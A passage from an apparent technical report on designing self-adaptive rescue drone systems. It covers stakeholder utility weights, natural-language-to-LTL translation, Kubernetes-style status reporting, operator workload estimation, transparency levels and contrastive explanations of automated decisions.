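The DEP entry records that longer intervals save power, but not how much delay people would accept to save it. A utility function expresses this trade-off as weights, but few people can say offhand that safety should have a weight of 0.65. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, therefore ask each person to compare two qualities at a time. They use an established decision method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which assigns 1 to "equally preferred", 3 to "moderately preferred", 5 to "strongly preferred", 7 to "very strongly preferred" and 9 to "extremely preferred", with even numbers for judgements in between.

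Suppose a drone operator rates safety over speed at 3, safety over energy saving at 5, and speed over energy saving at 2. The opposite comparisons are the reciprocals, so speed over safety is 1/3.

| | Safety | Speed | Energy saving | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Speed | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Energy saving | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

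The weights are the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix, scaled so that they add up to 1. With three qualities, a person can calculate them by hand by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of the product, and dividing it by the sum of the three cube roots, which is 3.80 here.

The answers should also be consistent with one another. If safety is worth 3 times as much as speed, and speed 2 times as much as energy saving, then safety should be worth 6 times as much as energy saving, but the operator said 5. The method measures this inconsistency with the principal eigenvalue of the matrix, λ, which equals the number of qualities, n, when the answers are fully consistent and is larger when they aren't. Here λ is about 3.004, so the consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1), is 0.002. Dividing this by 0.58, the average index of random three-by-three matrices, gives a consistency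 ratio of 0.003. This is well below the usual limit of 0.10, so the answers are acceptable. If the operator had rated safety and energy saving as equal, the ratio would have been 0.32, and the operator would have had to revise the answers.

Suppose the drones can reach the search area by two routes. Plan A goes around a power line, and plan B passes close to it. Each plan has a score from 0 to 1 for each quality, where 1 is best. The rescue commander prefers speed as strongly as the operator preferred safety, so the commander's weights are 0.23 for safety, 0.65 for speed and 0.12 for energy saving.

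| | Safety | Speed | Energy saving | Operator's total | Commander's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, around the power line | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.74** | 0.53 |
| Plan B, close to the power line | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.68 | **0.81** |

The operator's total for plan A is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.74. The operator's weights favour plan A and the commander's favour plan B, although the two people agree on the facts about the routes. Averaging their weights gives plan B 0.74 and plan A 0.63, so it selects the commander's plan rather than a compromise route. The operator's judgement would have to count about five times as much as the commander's for plan A to score higher.

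Wohlrab and Garlan check for agreement before they combine anything. They use Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which compares people's rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full agreement. The operator and the commander both rank energy saving last and differ only over the first two places, so they score 0.75. Even with this fairly high score, the two would choose different routes, so it is worth testing people's weights on a few real plans as well as comparing their rankings.

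If the participants' rankings conflict, they negotiate in three rounds. First, they anonymously answer open questions, such as when they think safety is especially important. They then read one another's reasons and can revise their comparisons. In the last round, they revise again or explain why they remain outside the consensus. Participants may also say that they don't know or don't care about a quality, or hand their vote to someone else. The final weights are an average in which some people's input can count for more than others'.

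In a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for any loss of safety. *A negotiation support system for defining utility functions for multi-stakeholder self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2022) therefore adds fixed constraints, such as a minimum battery charge. If aviation rules prohibit flying so close to a power line, the system rejects plan B before it calculates any score. The 2021 paper's sample formula multiplies the safety weight by the expected number of collisions, so a planner that maximised it as written would seek collisions. Designers first have to convert each measurement into a score where higher is better, and decide which values are good enough.

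In the 2022 study, 14 academics with experience of complex software tried the method in sessions of about an hour. Each played a stakeholder and negotiated by chat with a researcher who played another. The participants found the tool very useful for detecting and resolving conflicts, but 40% said it was not easy to use. Wohlrab and Garlan acknowledge that real stakeholders might argue harder for their positions, and that some might exaggerate a preference to cancel out someone else's.

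### From a sentence to a formula

Weights suit qualities that people can trade against one another, but many instructions concern the order of events. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "always", **F** means "eventually" and **U** means "until". Consider the sentence "Whenever the battery is low, the drone must not search until it has recharged." In LTL it becomes:

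`G (low → (¬search U recharged))`

The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Software can use this formula to check whether a flight plan could break the requirement, or to monitor the drone for violations during the mission.

Since few operators write LTL, researchers have built tools to translate ordinary sentences into it. Lang2LTL, a 2023 system for robots, finds the phrases that refer to places, matches them to landmarks on a map, and then translates the rest of the command. The nl2spec tool, which Cosler and colleagues published the same year, uses a language model to show which part of the sentence produced which part of the formula. A person can correct one part without rewriting the whole. In the battery example, such a person would need to look out for several mistakes:

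- If the translation omits **G**, the formula applies only to the first moment of the flight.
- If it reads "whenever" as "only when", it prohibits the drone from stopping the search for any other reason.
- The operator **U** also requires that the recharging eventually happens. A drone that lands with a low battery and stays there until the mission ends would break the formula, although it obeyed the sentence. Logicians use a "weak until" for this case.
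- "Low" may mean 25% charge to the operator, while the software connects the word to an alarm that sounds at 10%.

The last mistake is the hardest for translation tools to avoid. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing tools, including nl2spec, translated the logic of a sentence very accurately but struggled to connect its terms to a particular environment. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a test that required this connection. Its own translator produced grammatically valid formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Lang2LTL scored 2.1%, and general language models from 2024 scored 15.4% at best, even when given examples. Today's models are much stronger, so these results are more useful for showing where errors occur than for judging the best current tools.

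Automatic checks missed most of the errors in the same test. Of the new translator's formulas, 86.2% were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. At least 58% of all its formulas therefore passed these checks but had the wrong meaning. Only someone who knows what the sentence was supposed to mean can find such errors.

Some requirements are also much harder to translate than others. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a test in which six language models each translated 15 requirements five times. About 75% of first attempts were correct, but the rate for individual requirements ranged from 17% to 100%. For 12 of the 15, every model produced at least one correct translation in five attempts, but for the hardest, only two models did. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which translation is correct.

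*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as the required formula grew larger and its time operators became more deeply nested, while sentence length mattered less consistently. People can therefore help by giving two simple instructions instead of one with an "until" inside an "unless".

Some sentences have no correct translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a requirement in nl2spec's test set, "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", whose meaning remained unclear even beside the reference formula. In a rescue, the software should ask the operator to clarify such a sentence. For clearer sentences, it can show the operator short example flights and ask which ones the instruction permits. English and Walker's benchmark includes sample sequences of events for checking formulas, and people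 can judge such sequences without reading logic. An example flight in which the drone lands and never recharges would immediately reveal the problem with "until".

### Intents in computer networks

Telecommunications engineers have worked out a fuller exchange about goals, in which the system also reports back. They call the goal an intent. RFC 9315, a 2022 document from the Internet Research Task Force, defines an intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes that a person states without specifying how to achieve them. One of its examples combines an aim, a permitted sacrifice and a limit. The network should maximise its use of capacity, even at the expense of service quality, unless quality has fallen by 20% or more from its historical average.

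RFC 9315 divides the work into fulfilment and assurance. For fulfilment, the software translates the intent into network settings and asks the user about anything unclear. In its model, an intent takes several rounds to become complete and valid. For assurance, the software monitors the network, compares its behaviour with the intent and corrects any drift. It reports the results in the terms of the original intent, so the user doesn't have to interpret thousands of device readings. RFC 9315 describes concepts but does not define the messages for this exchange.

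TM Forum, an industry association of telecommunications companies, has defined such messages. Its documents distinguish the owner of an intent, who states it, from the handler, the software that must fulfil it. The handler can accept or reject the intent, and then reports whether the network is meeting it. Extensions let the owner test whether an intent would be feasible before issuing it, or ask for the best result the handler could offer. The owner can learn that a goal cannot be met and receive an alternative in the same format. The reliability of that answer depends on the handler's model of the network.

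The same messages would work for a drone team. Before committing to a search of 6 kilometres of river, the commander could check whether the drones can finish by nightfall. The ground station might report that they can cover only 4 kilometres at the requested image quality. The commander could then shorten the search, accept poorer images or call for more drones.

### Fixed limits, negotiable values and substitute goals

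Some goals must stay the same during a mission, while others depend on who is present and what has happened. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers non-negotiable limits set by law, regulation and safety, and soft ethics covers the choices that remain within them. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, aviation rules are fixed, but the balance between data quality, residents' privacy and disturbance to wildlife can change with the season and the people concerned.

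Autili and colleagues argue that designers cannot settle such preferences in advance and should instead specify how the system will collect them, detect conflicts and keep every agreement within the fixed limits. Their proposal is a research agenda without a working system. Its hardest problem is that people may disagree about whether a value such as privacy has been respected. The distinction between preferences and fixed limits is still useful for a goal screen, where a drone operator should be able to see which settings can be changed, which are locked, and why.

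*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) puts values such as privacy into a goal model beside the system's other goals. Software then translates the model into rules of the form "when … then … unless". One such rule requires the system to explain an adaptation within two minutes of making it. Lawyers or doctors can read these rules, and a program can search them for conflicts.

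In their medical example, a patient who wears health sensors reduces their consent to monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue, so the system deadlocks. The program found this conflict before anyone used the system and identified the two rules responsible. A similar conflict could arise in a river search if one rule stops drones from filming private gardens, another requires continuous video of a possible victim, and that person drifts past a garden. People should settle that case before the mission, for instance by adding "unless the video shows a possible victim" to the filming rule. When a conflict appears only during operation, Silva Junior and colleagues let a person decide and record the reasons. Tools that reduce a conflict to the smallest group of incompatible goals can make that decision easier.

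Sometimes a system can't reach its goal, and engineers can prepare for the foreseeable cases. In Vassev's method, they ask what might threaten each goal and define supporting or alternative objectives for the system to pursue. Vassev argues for doing as much of this as possible in advance, because finding new alternatives during operation is complex and error-prone.

Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, outline what a learning system would have to do in situations that nobody foresaw. It would have to recognise that it cannot reach its goal, find out whether it can come close and whether partial success is better than failure, and then identify substitute goals to adopt itself or propose to a person. People can state beforehand, as part of each goal, whether the system may change it. Dusparic and Cardozo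 present this as a direction for research, and they want work on ethical principles to come before systems that set their own goals.

A relaxed requirement and a substitute goal need different treatment. If the commander has accepted intervals of up to 20 minutes, a drone that returns after 15 minutes need not ask for approval. If the drones can no longer search the whole river before dark, any replacement goal changes the mission's purpose. They could search the nearest 4 kilometres carefully or all 6 kilometres with less overlap between images. The better choice may depend on a witness's account that only the commander has heard.

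The proposal should therefore include the original goal, why it can't be met, and what each substitute would leave undone. Like the alert for a possible sighting, it also needs a deadline and a default action. Once the commander chooses, the new goal must reach every drone and screen, because an operator who still sees the old one will misjudge what the drones do next.

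## Report the system's state, and the people's

When a commander replaces a goal mid-mission, every drone needs the new goal, and every operator needs to see what the drones are doing about it. A dashboard meets only the second need, because it displays data without changing the system. A runtime model meets both, because changes pass both ways between the model and the system.

Researchers call this two-way link a causal connection, a term from Pattie Maes's work on programs that contain a description of themselves. *Models@run.time*, a survey of 271 papers by Bencomo, Götz and Song, defines a runtime model as a causally connected self-representation of a system that emphasises its structure, behaviour or goals and that people or software can manipulate while the system runs. The survey treats the connection as essential. Only 80 of 95 papers from the field's workshops qualified, partly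 because some early contributors wrote about executable models, which a computer can run without any link to another running system.

For a drone team, a model of structure lists the drones, their cameras and their radio links. A model of behaviour can be each drone's state machine, with its current task marked. A model of goals can be the goal tree for the search, with the current state of each branch. Any of these can include uncertainty. Suppose a drone was flying at 8 metres per second when its last message arrived, 5 seconds ago. If it hasn't sped up, it is within 40 metres of its position on the map, so a circle of that size gives the operator more information than a dot.

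The causal connection is useful and risky because the software acts on an operator's changes to the model, whether or not they are correct. If an operator marks a thermal camera as broken, the planning software stops assigning thermal searches to that drone. If the operator marks the wrong drone, the software stops assigning thermal searches to a drone whose camera works. Designers therefore have to decide who may change which part of the model.

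### One record for people and controllers

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications in containers on a group of computers called a cluster. A container packages a program with everything it needs. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the project, found in its annual survey that 82% of container users ran Kubernetes in production.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, almost every Kubernetes object has a "spec", which describes its desired state, and a "status", which describes its observed state. If the spec of a web server asks for three running copies and one crashes, a program called a controller detects the difference and starts a replacement. Kubernetes' *API Conventions* recommends letting users write the spec but only read the status, and letting controllers write the status but only read the spec. Users can then change the system only by changing the spec,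 and they can't hide a fault by editing the status.

The spec holds the latest goal, not the orders that led to it. If someone raises the number of copies from 2 to 5 and then lowers it to 3, the controllers may go straight to 3. If a drone team used the same principle, a drone that lost radio contact and missed four changes to its search area would need only the current area when it reconnected.

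The status usually includes a list of conditions, short statements such as "Available" that summarise the details. Kubernetes' *KEP-1623* (2020), an adopted design proposal, gave conditions a standard form. Each condition has a type, a value of True, False or Unknown, a one-word reason that programs can check, and the time of the last change, and it can include a message for people. The reason must never be empty, because the program that sets the condition has more information about the cause than any program that reads it later.

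The Kubernetes documentation's page on deployments follows a failure through such a record. Someone updates a web server, and the controller tries to create a new copy. The cluster refuses because a quota limits the number of copies. The message in the record lists one copy requested, three in use and two allowed. The conditions then change as follows.

| Moment | Available | Progressing | ReplicaFailure |
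|---|---|---|---|
| The quota blocks the new copy | True | True (ReplicaSetUpdated) | True (FailedCreate) |
| The deadline for progress passes | True | False (ProgressDeadlineExceeded) | True (FailedCreate) |
| Someone raises the quota and the update finishes | True | True (NewReplicaSetAvailable) | No longer listed |

Kubernetes only reports the stalled update. A person, or another program that reads the same record, has to raise the quota, shut down other copies or return to the previous version. If they raise the quota, the controller can finish the update without a new instruction, because the new version is still in the spec.

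The example also shows how a correct record can mislead. "Available" stays True because enough copies are running, so an administrator who checks only that condition would miss the failed update. "Progressing" is True both during an update and after it finishes, and only the reason distinguishes the two. Under the project's conventions, condition names should make sense to humans, and "Progressing" does not meet that standard.

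### Show operators the tasks and the urgent alerts

Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that the runtime models in Bencomo's survey mostly describe software architecture and goals and rarely describe people. For Drone Response, they designed models that also serve the operators. The causal link in these models is looser than in Kubernetes, since a change may appear only as a different screen layout or a longer pause before a drone acts.

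One of them, the task view, shows what every drone is doing. A program on the ground station picks out task changes from all the drones' status messages and publishes them. The operator's screen then shows the drones' task diagrams merged into one, with a coloured token marking each drone's current task. In the published example, an operator can see at a glance that the green drone is on standby, red and orange are searching, purple is watching an area, and blue is following the victim it detected.

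Alert triage determines which messages interrupt the operator. Rescue staff set the default rules. Essential alerts always appear. The others have a priority from 1 to 5 and appear only while the total is below a maximum. If the maximum is six and four essential alerts are showing, two others can appear. The rules can change during a mission, at an operator's request or when the operator seems overloaded. The system needs to keep withheld alerts where operators can find them, or operators may think the mission has fewer problems than it does.

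People's need for reports also changes with experience. Each drone reserves a tunnel of airspace before it flies, to avoid collisions. While the Drone Response team was testing this feature, it required a status message for every request and authorisation. Once testing had validated the feature, the team hid the messages, and operators now see the reservations only if they ask.

### Estimate how busy the operator is

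Drones also need to know whether an operator has time to answer. Questionnaires are impractical during a rescue, and most rescuers would not welcome sensors on their bodies. Cleland-Huang and colleagues therefore propose to estimate workload from what the software already records: how many drones and alerts an operator has on screen, and how quickly the operator responds. To protect privacy, the software does not keep these data from one session to the next. Their initial formula, in slightly simplified notation, gives the workload W at time step i:

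`W = w1·N + Σ [ 0.7^(i−j) · (w2·L(j) + w3·M(j) + w4·H(j)) + w5·D(j) ]`

The sum covers every time step j in a recent period, up to and including the present.

| Term | Meaning | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Largest number of drones in the air during the period | w1 = 4 |
| L(j), M(j), H(j) | Number of alerts of low, medium and high criticality at step j | w2 = 1, w3 = 2, w4 = 3 |
| D(j) | Total time the operator took to answer the alerts from step j that require or allow a response | w5 = 1 |
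| 0.7^(i−j) | Decay, which removes 30% of an alert's remaining weight at each step | none |

A highly critical alert therefore adds 3 points when it appears and about 0.5 points five steps later, but a late response counts in full until it drops out of the period.

The published example covers 11 time steps for one operator. The operator leaves a battery warning at 30% to the automatic safeguards and accepts one drone's change of altitude. The operator doesn't answer a request to confirm a victim, so the drone waits and then decides by itself to track the person. When a battery falls to 15%, the operator sends that drone home, and later approves launching a replacement. The score for this example is 34.135. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest that above a threshold, for example 60, drones could replace requests for help with messages that need no answer. The score could also adjust how long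 a drone waits for a response.

With these weights, 15 drones would reach 60 points without any alerts. Four drones with a highly critical alert at each of the 11 steps would score only about 26, and slow responses would have to add the other 34 points to reach 60. The number of drones and the response times therefore affect the score much more than the seriousness of the alerts. An operator who responds quickly to a series of emergencies could be close to exhaustion and still have a low score.

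The threshold of 60 is only an illustration, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues had not validated the workload model in studies with people when they described it in 2024. They had built the task view and parts of the alert software, but the model was only planned for the full system. Testing it will be difficult, because earlier studies of their screens used a simulator, where a crash causes no stress. The score also cannot account for a radio call or an injured colleague. Operators should be able to see their score and correct it, for instance with a button marked "busy", because otherwise the drones would act on a score that the operators cannot dispute.

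### How much should the system disclose?

Even when a system detects that an operator has time, it still has to select how much to show. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which has three levels. At level 1 the system reports its purpose and current actions, at level 2 its reasons, and at level 3 the results it expects. A drone on a new route could report that it is searching the east bank (level 1), that glare has made the west bank unreadable (level 2), and that it expects to finish in 12 minutes with 30% of its battery left (level 3).

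Researchers have tested these levels mainly with simulated teams of vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants gave orders to several unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency. Researchers in Western Australia have since run a series of experiments on a similar task, which *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

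In each mission, the participant chooses between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. These three qualities have different weights, and rain or traffic along a route can change a vehicle's scores. A program recommends one vehicle and is wrong in one mission out of five. At low transparency, the screen shows how the program weighted the qualities. At high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the program rated better on each quality and how it calculated the scores. If the program did not account for the rain, the rain symbol is missing from its chart, so an attentive participant can find the error. The main measure is correct reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

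Earlier experiments with this kind of task mostly favoured disclosure. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), participants took an average of 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions with high transparency and 18.0 seconds with medium transparency. They also rated their workload slightly lower with high transparency (53.0 against 57.6). Their trust was higher when the program was more reliable, but did not depend on transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that high transparency improved correct reliance, speed, workload and trust. Labels showing how confident the program was did not make people's decisions more accurate.

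Tatasciore and colleagues then tested whether people should choose the transparency level themselves. In their first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions each, some with low transparency, some with high, and some where they could choose. High transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate than low transparency. Across both experiments, participants given the choice selected high transparency in 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but having the choice did not improve their decisions. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a small to medium effect, so a small sample probably doesn't explain these results. When they combined the data from all their studies of this task, high transparency again improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload. High transparency therefore appears to help on average, but too little for every experiment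 to detect.

The benefit of extra information may depend partly on whether the program also makes a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Extra information made decisions faster and reduced workload, but it improved accuracy only when the program also recommended a vehicle. The recommendations made people more accurate overall but worse at judging whether the program's information was correct. Someone who must catch a drone's errors may therefore do better if they examine the evidence before they see the drone's conclusion.

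The type of information also matters. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report two experiments in which participants steered simulated ships away from collisions using advice from an imperfect program. Participants followed the advice more and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the situation the program used. Showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation did not help. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, reviews covering several kinds of task have found that transparency helps people rely on systems correctly, typically without slowing them down. However, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier comparison of five experiments in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and one study suggested that it increased mental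 effort.

These findings seem to contradict Miller's argument that people who follow everything a machine does save little mental work, but the situations differ. People in the experiments had to make a decision anyway, and the extra information reduced the arithmetic they had to do. Miller was concerned with people who keep track of routine actions that need no decision from them. The experiments also used students who made one decision at a time, while drone operators must watch several aircraft at once. When the operator must decide about a possible sighting, the experiments support giving the reason for a low score, such as glare, along with the score, as the worksheet does. For a routine turn at the end of a search strip, the token in the task view is enough.

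### Signs that the report has gone wrong

Old data often look exactly like current data, and Kubernetes has two ways of showing when data are out of date. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, each computer in a cluster renews a small record every 10 seconds. If the control software receives no update for 50 seconds, it changes the computer's "Ready" condition to Unknown and stops sending most new work there. Each condition can also include the version number of the spec it describes. If the spec has reached version 12 and the condition still refers to version 9, the condition is out of date. A drone screen could use the same check after a change of goal by showing which version of the search plan each drone has confirmed.

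Frequent updates can overload a system. Kubernetes dropped a field for the last sign of life from its standard conditions because constantly rewriting it overloaded large clusters. Cleland-Huang and colleagues start from what each reader needs. In their drone system, operators need alerts about automatic safety actions at least once a second, but requests to check an image should come no more than once every 10 seconds, so that people have time to answer. The designers then check whether the drones and radios can deliver data that fast. If they can't, the designers must relax the requirement or change the equipment.

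Triage can hide an excess of alerts by shortening the list without reducing the number of events. This may be happening if operators hear about a fault from a colleague over the radio before they see it on screen, or if they keep opening the list of suppressed alerts. A count of those alerts on the main screen would show how much the system is leaving out.

A model that no longer matches the system is the hardest failure to notice, because each part of the record can look normal. In Kubernetes, if someone rebuilds a computer under its old name without deleting its record, the software treats it as the old computer. A spare drone that takes over the name "blue" could likewise be listed with a thermal camera it doesn't have. Two controllers with overlapping rules about which copies belong to them will work against each other, and the likely sign is that copies keep starting and stopping although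 nobody has changed the goal. With drones, the signs are that the screen offers commands the drone cannot carry out, and that its token reads "searching" while an observer on the riverbank can see it hovering. The operator should then act on what the observer sees and report the mismatch to the developers.

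## Explain decisions and results, and check that people understood

An accurate status report shows what a drone is doing, but an operator who has to decide whether to overrule it also needs to know why. A drone that descends because of fog looks the same on the map as one that descends because of a faulty altimeter. The software has to find the cause and explain it in a form the operator can use, in time for the decision.

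### From a cause to an explanation

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of 105 studies, describes a loop that Blumreiter and colleagues proposed in 2019 for explaining a system's behaviour. The loop is called MAB-EX, short for monitor, analyse, build and explain. It resembles MAPE but ends with an explanation instead of a change to the system. The software monitors the system through sensors or logs and analyses its behaviour to find the factors that explain it. It then builds an explanation from a simplified model of the system and presents it to a particular reader, who may be a person or another system. Blumreiter and colleagues implemented only part of the loop, so it is more useful as a list of design decisions than as a finished tool.

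*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a research seminar report, gives an example of what each step has to produce. A navigation system routes a car off the motorway and back on at the next junction, and the driver wonders why. Monitoring has to keep the traffic messages the car received and the routes it calculated. Analysis has to find the message that changed the route, which reported an accident. The build step has to connect the accident to the new route by showing that the accident blocks the motorway, so the usually slower road is now faster. An accident symbol on the map is enough for the driver, but an engineer would rather see the message log.

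According to the seminar report, a symbol, text or log explains something to a group of readers only if a typical member of the group understands the thing after reading it. The log is therefore an explanation for the engineer but not for most drivers, although it contains the same information as the symbol. Developers have to test what they write on its readers to find out whether it is an explanation.

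They also have to decide when to explain. According to Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, people need an explanation when a system's behaviour differs from what they expected. While people are using a system, this happens in three kinds of situation:

- The system doesn't carry out a command. In one of their examples, a household robot ignores an order to hang the washing on the balcony because rain is likely.
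- Something fails, through a fault in the system or a mistake by the user. A printer keeps using the wrong paper size, for example, because of a forgotten setting on the user's phone.
- The system acts on information that the user doesn't have, as the drone does when it detects fog.

People need explanations more when a system's behaviour is complex, costly or rare. The first time a drone descends in fog, its operator should get a message, but after the tenth time, a symbol may be enough.

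Software can explain continuously, on request, or when it detects a trigger such as unusual behaviour. Beyer and colleagues warn that continuous explanations can make people overlook the important ones. Explanations on request avoid this, but only help operators who have already noticed something odd. A well-chosen trigger can alert an operator who hasn't noticed. The timing can also vary with the purpose. In the fog, the operator needs one line immediately, while a developer investigating a crash can wait a week for a detailed reconstruction.

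### The simplest method: event, action and reason

Drone Response explains adaptations with templates. Whenever a drone adapts, it collects a short description of the event, its own response and the reason for the response. As Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe, software then chooses a template and inserts the three pieces. There are four templates, because the trigger can lie outside or inside the drone, and either the drone or a person can initiate the change. Filled in for the river search, they could read:

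| Trigger | The drone initiates the change | A person initiates the change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the drone | Blue identified fog in the environment. Therefore, adapting altitude to 20 metres and speed to 5 metres per second to keep images clear. | Blue identified thinner fog in the environment. Therefore, need normal speed to finish before dark. |
| Inside the drone | Blue observed a low battery. Therefore, returning to launch to avoid a crash. | Blue observed blurred images due to a wet lens. Therefore, need a landing to clean the lens. |

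With fixed wording, operators learn where in the sentence to look, and the software can't add a reason that isn't in the drone's data. But the reason is only as good as the phrase a developer attached to the rule, and a single slot doesn't suit a decision with several causes.

The templates are also worded as if the drone noticed the event. The operator in the fog restored the drone's speed because a storm was approaching, but only the operator knew about the storm. A record that "Blue identified a storm" would be false, and a developer who read it later might look for a storm sensor that doesn't exist. A field for the source of the information would prevent this.

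Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, built such explanations into the operators' screen. The event appears beside the drone on the map, and a box in the drone's colour gives the details and has buttons to acknowledge, suspend or configure the behaviour. The box opens automatically to save the operators time.

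In a test of an early version, 26 undergraduates from a class on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and described what they thought was happening. Some recordings contained errors, such as a drone mistaking a ball for a person and following it. When several events occurred at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them. The students knew about drones, so a less experienced audience would probably have done no better.

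Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the design. The box now includes the video frames behind the drone's decision, so that an operator can check the evidence without searching the screen. It opens only when the drone's confidence is below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border shows that the drone is acting by itself. This gives operators less to read, but if a drone is very confident that a ball is a person, only the border appears. The rule would be safer if it also used the reliability score, which drops when a scene differs from the training data, and if actions with serious consequences always opened the box.

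### Name the alternative and what it would cost

A template explains why a drone did something, but people often want to know why it didn't do something else. An operator who sees a drone descend may wonder why it didn't switch to its thermal camera. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for taking one action instead of another.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, generates such answers for software that chooses actions based on its beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The software stores its options as a tree, with goals at the top and actions at the bottom. To explain an action, the method collects three kinds of factor from the tree: the goals the action serves, the beliefs that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the preferences that decided between the remaining options.

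In Winikoff's example, an office robot can get coffee from the kitchen, the office of a colleague called Ann, or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the robot fetches its own. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six factors. The robot wants kitchen coffee, has a card, and could have borrowed one. Ann is not in her office. The robot prefers its own card to a borrowed one, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two factors: the robot has a card and prefers to use it. Naming an alternative shortens the answer because the software leaves out the goals and choices that both options share.

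Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten factors.

When a plan has to balance several qualities, it is often useful to explain the trade-offs by describing an alternative plan, what it would improve and what it would make worse. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) apply this kind of contrastive explanation to planning with Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model the probability of each possible result of an action.

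The two routes past the power line can serve as an example. With the operator's weights, the planner chose the longer route around the line. Suppose this route takes 12 minutes and 30% of the battery, while the direct route takes 7 minutes and 22% but passes within 10 metres of the line. The operator's screen could show:

*Blue is flying around the power line. The direct route would save 5 minutes and 8% of the battery, but would pass within 10 metres of the line. At the current priorities, the added risk outweighs the savings.*

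A developer who wants to check this message needs the calculation behind it.

| Quality | Weight | Score, around the line | Score, direct | Effect of choosing the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.195 |
| Speed | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.115 |
| Energy saving | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.024 |
| Weighted total | | 0.737 | 0.681 | −0.056 |

The system can also calculate how much the weights would have to change to reverse the decision. If weight shifts from safety to speed while the weight for energy saving stays the same, the planner switches to the direct route when the safety weight falls below 0.58. The current safety weight is 0.65, so a modest change in priorities would reverse the choice. An operator who learns this may want to consult the commander, who cares more about speed. In the message itself, minutes and metres are better than scores because people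 can compare them with what they know about the river.

### Choose which decisions to explain

A route can contain hundreds of decisions, and most hardly matter. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, find the important ones by comparing the best and worst available action at each point. In their example, a robot crosses a grid of squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. On square 10 it can go east, which leaves an expected distance of 5.67 squares, or south, which leaves 9.67. If the difference of 4 squares is above a threshold that the user sets, the software treats the square as critical and explains the move.

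The software can give two reasons for a move. One is the move's effect on the result, such as "because it leads to the shortest route". The other is flexibility. For example, going east from square 10 leaves the robot four options at later critical squares, while going south leaves two.

Chen and colleagues tested these explanations online with 100 people, who each saw routes on three maps with seven versions of the explanation. The versions ranged from no explanation to a combination of critical squares and both reasons. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood each one and how much they trusted it to be correct, and the researchers recorded how long they took.

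People rated their understanding higher when they were given a reason for a single move. The reason about the shortest route also clearly raised trust, but the reason about flexibility hardly did. People took less time with explanations of only the critical moves than with a list of every move, but they understood less. The combined version did not raise understanding, although the researchers had expected it to, but people processed it much faster than the full list.

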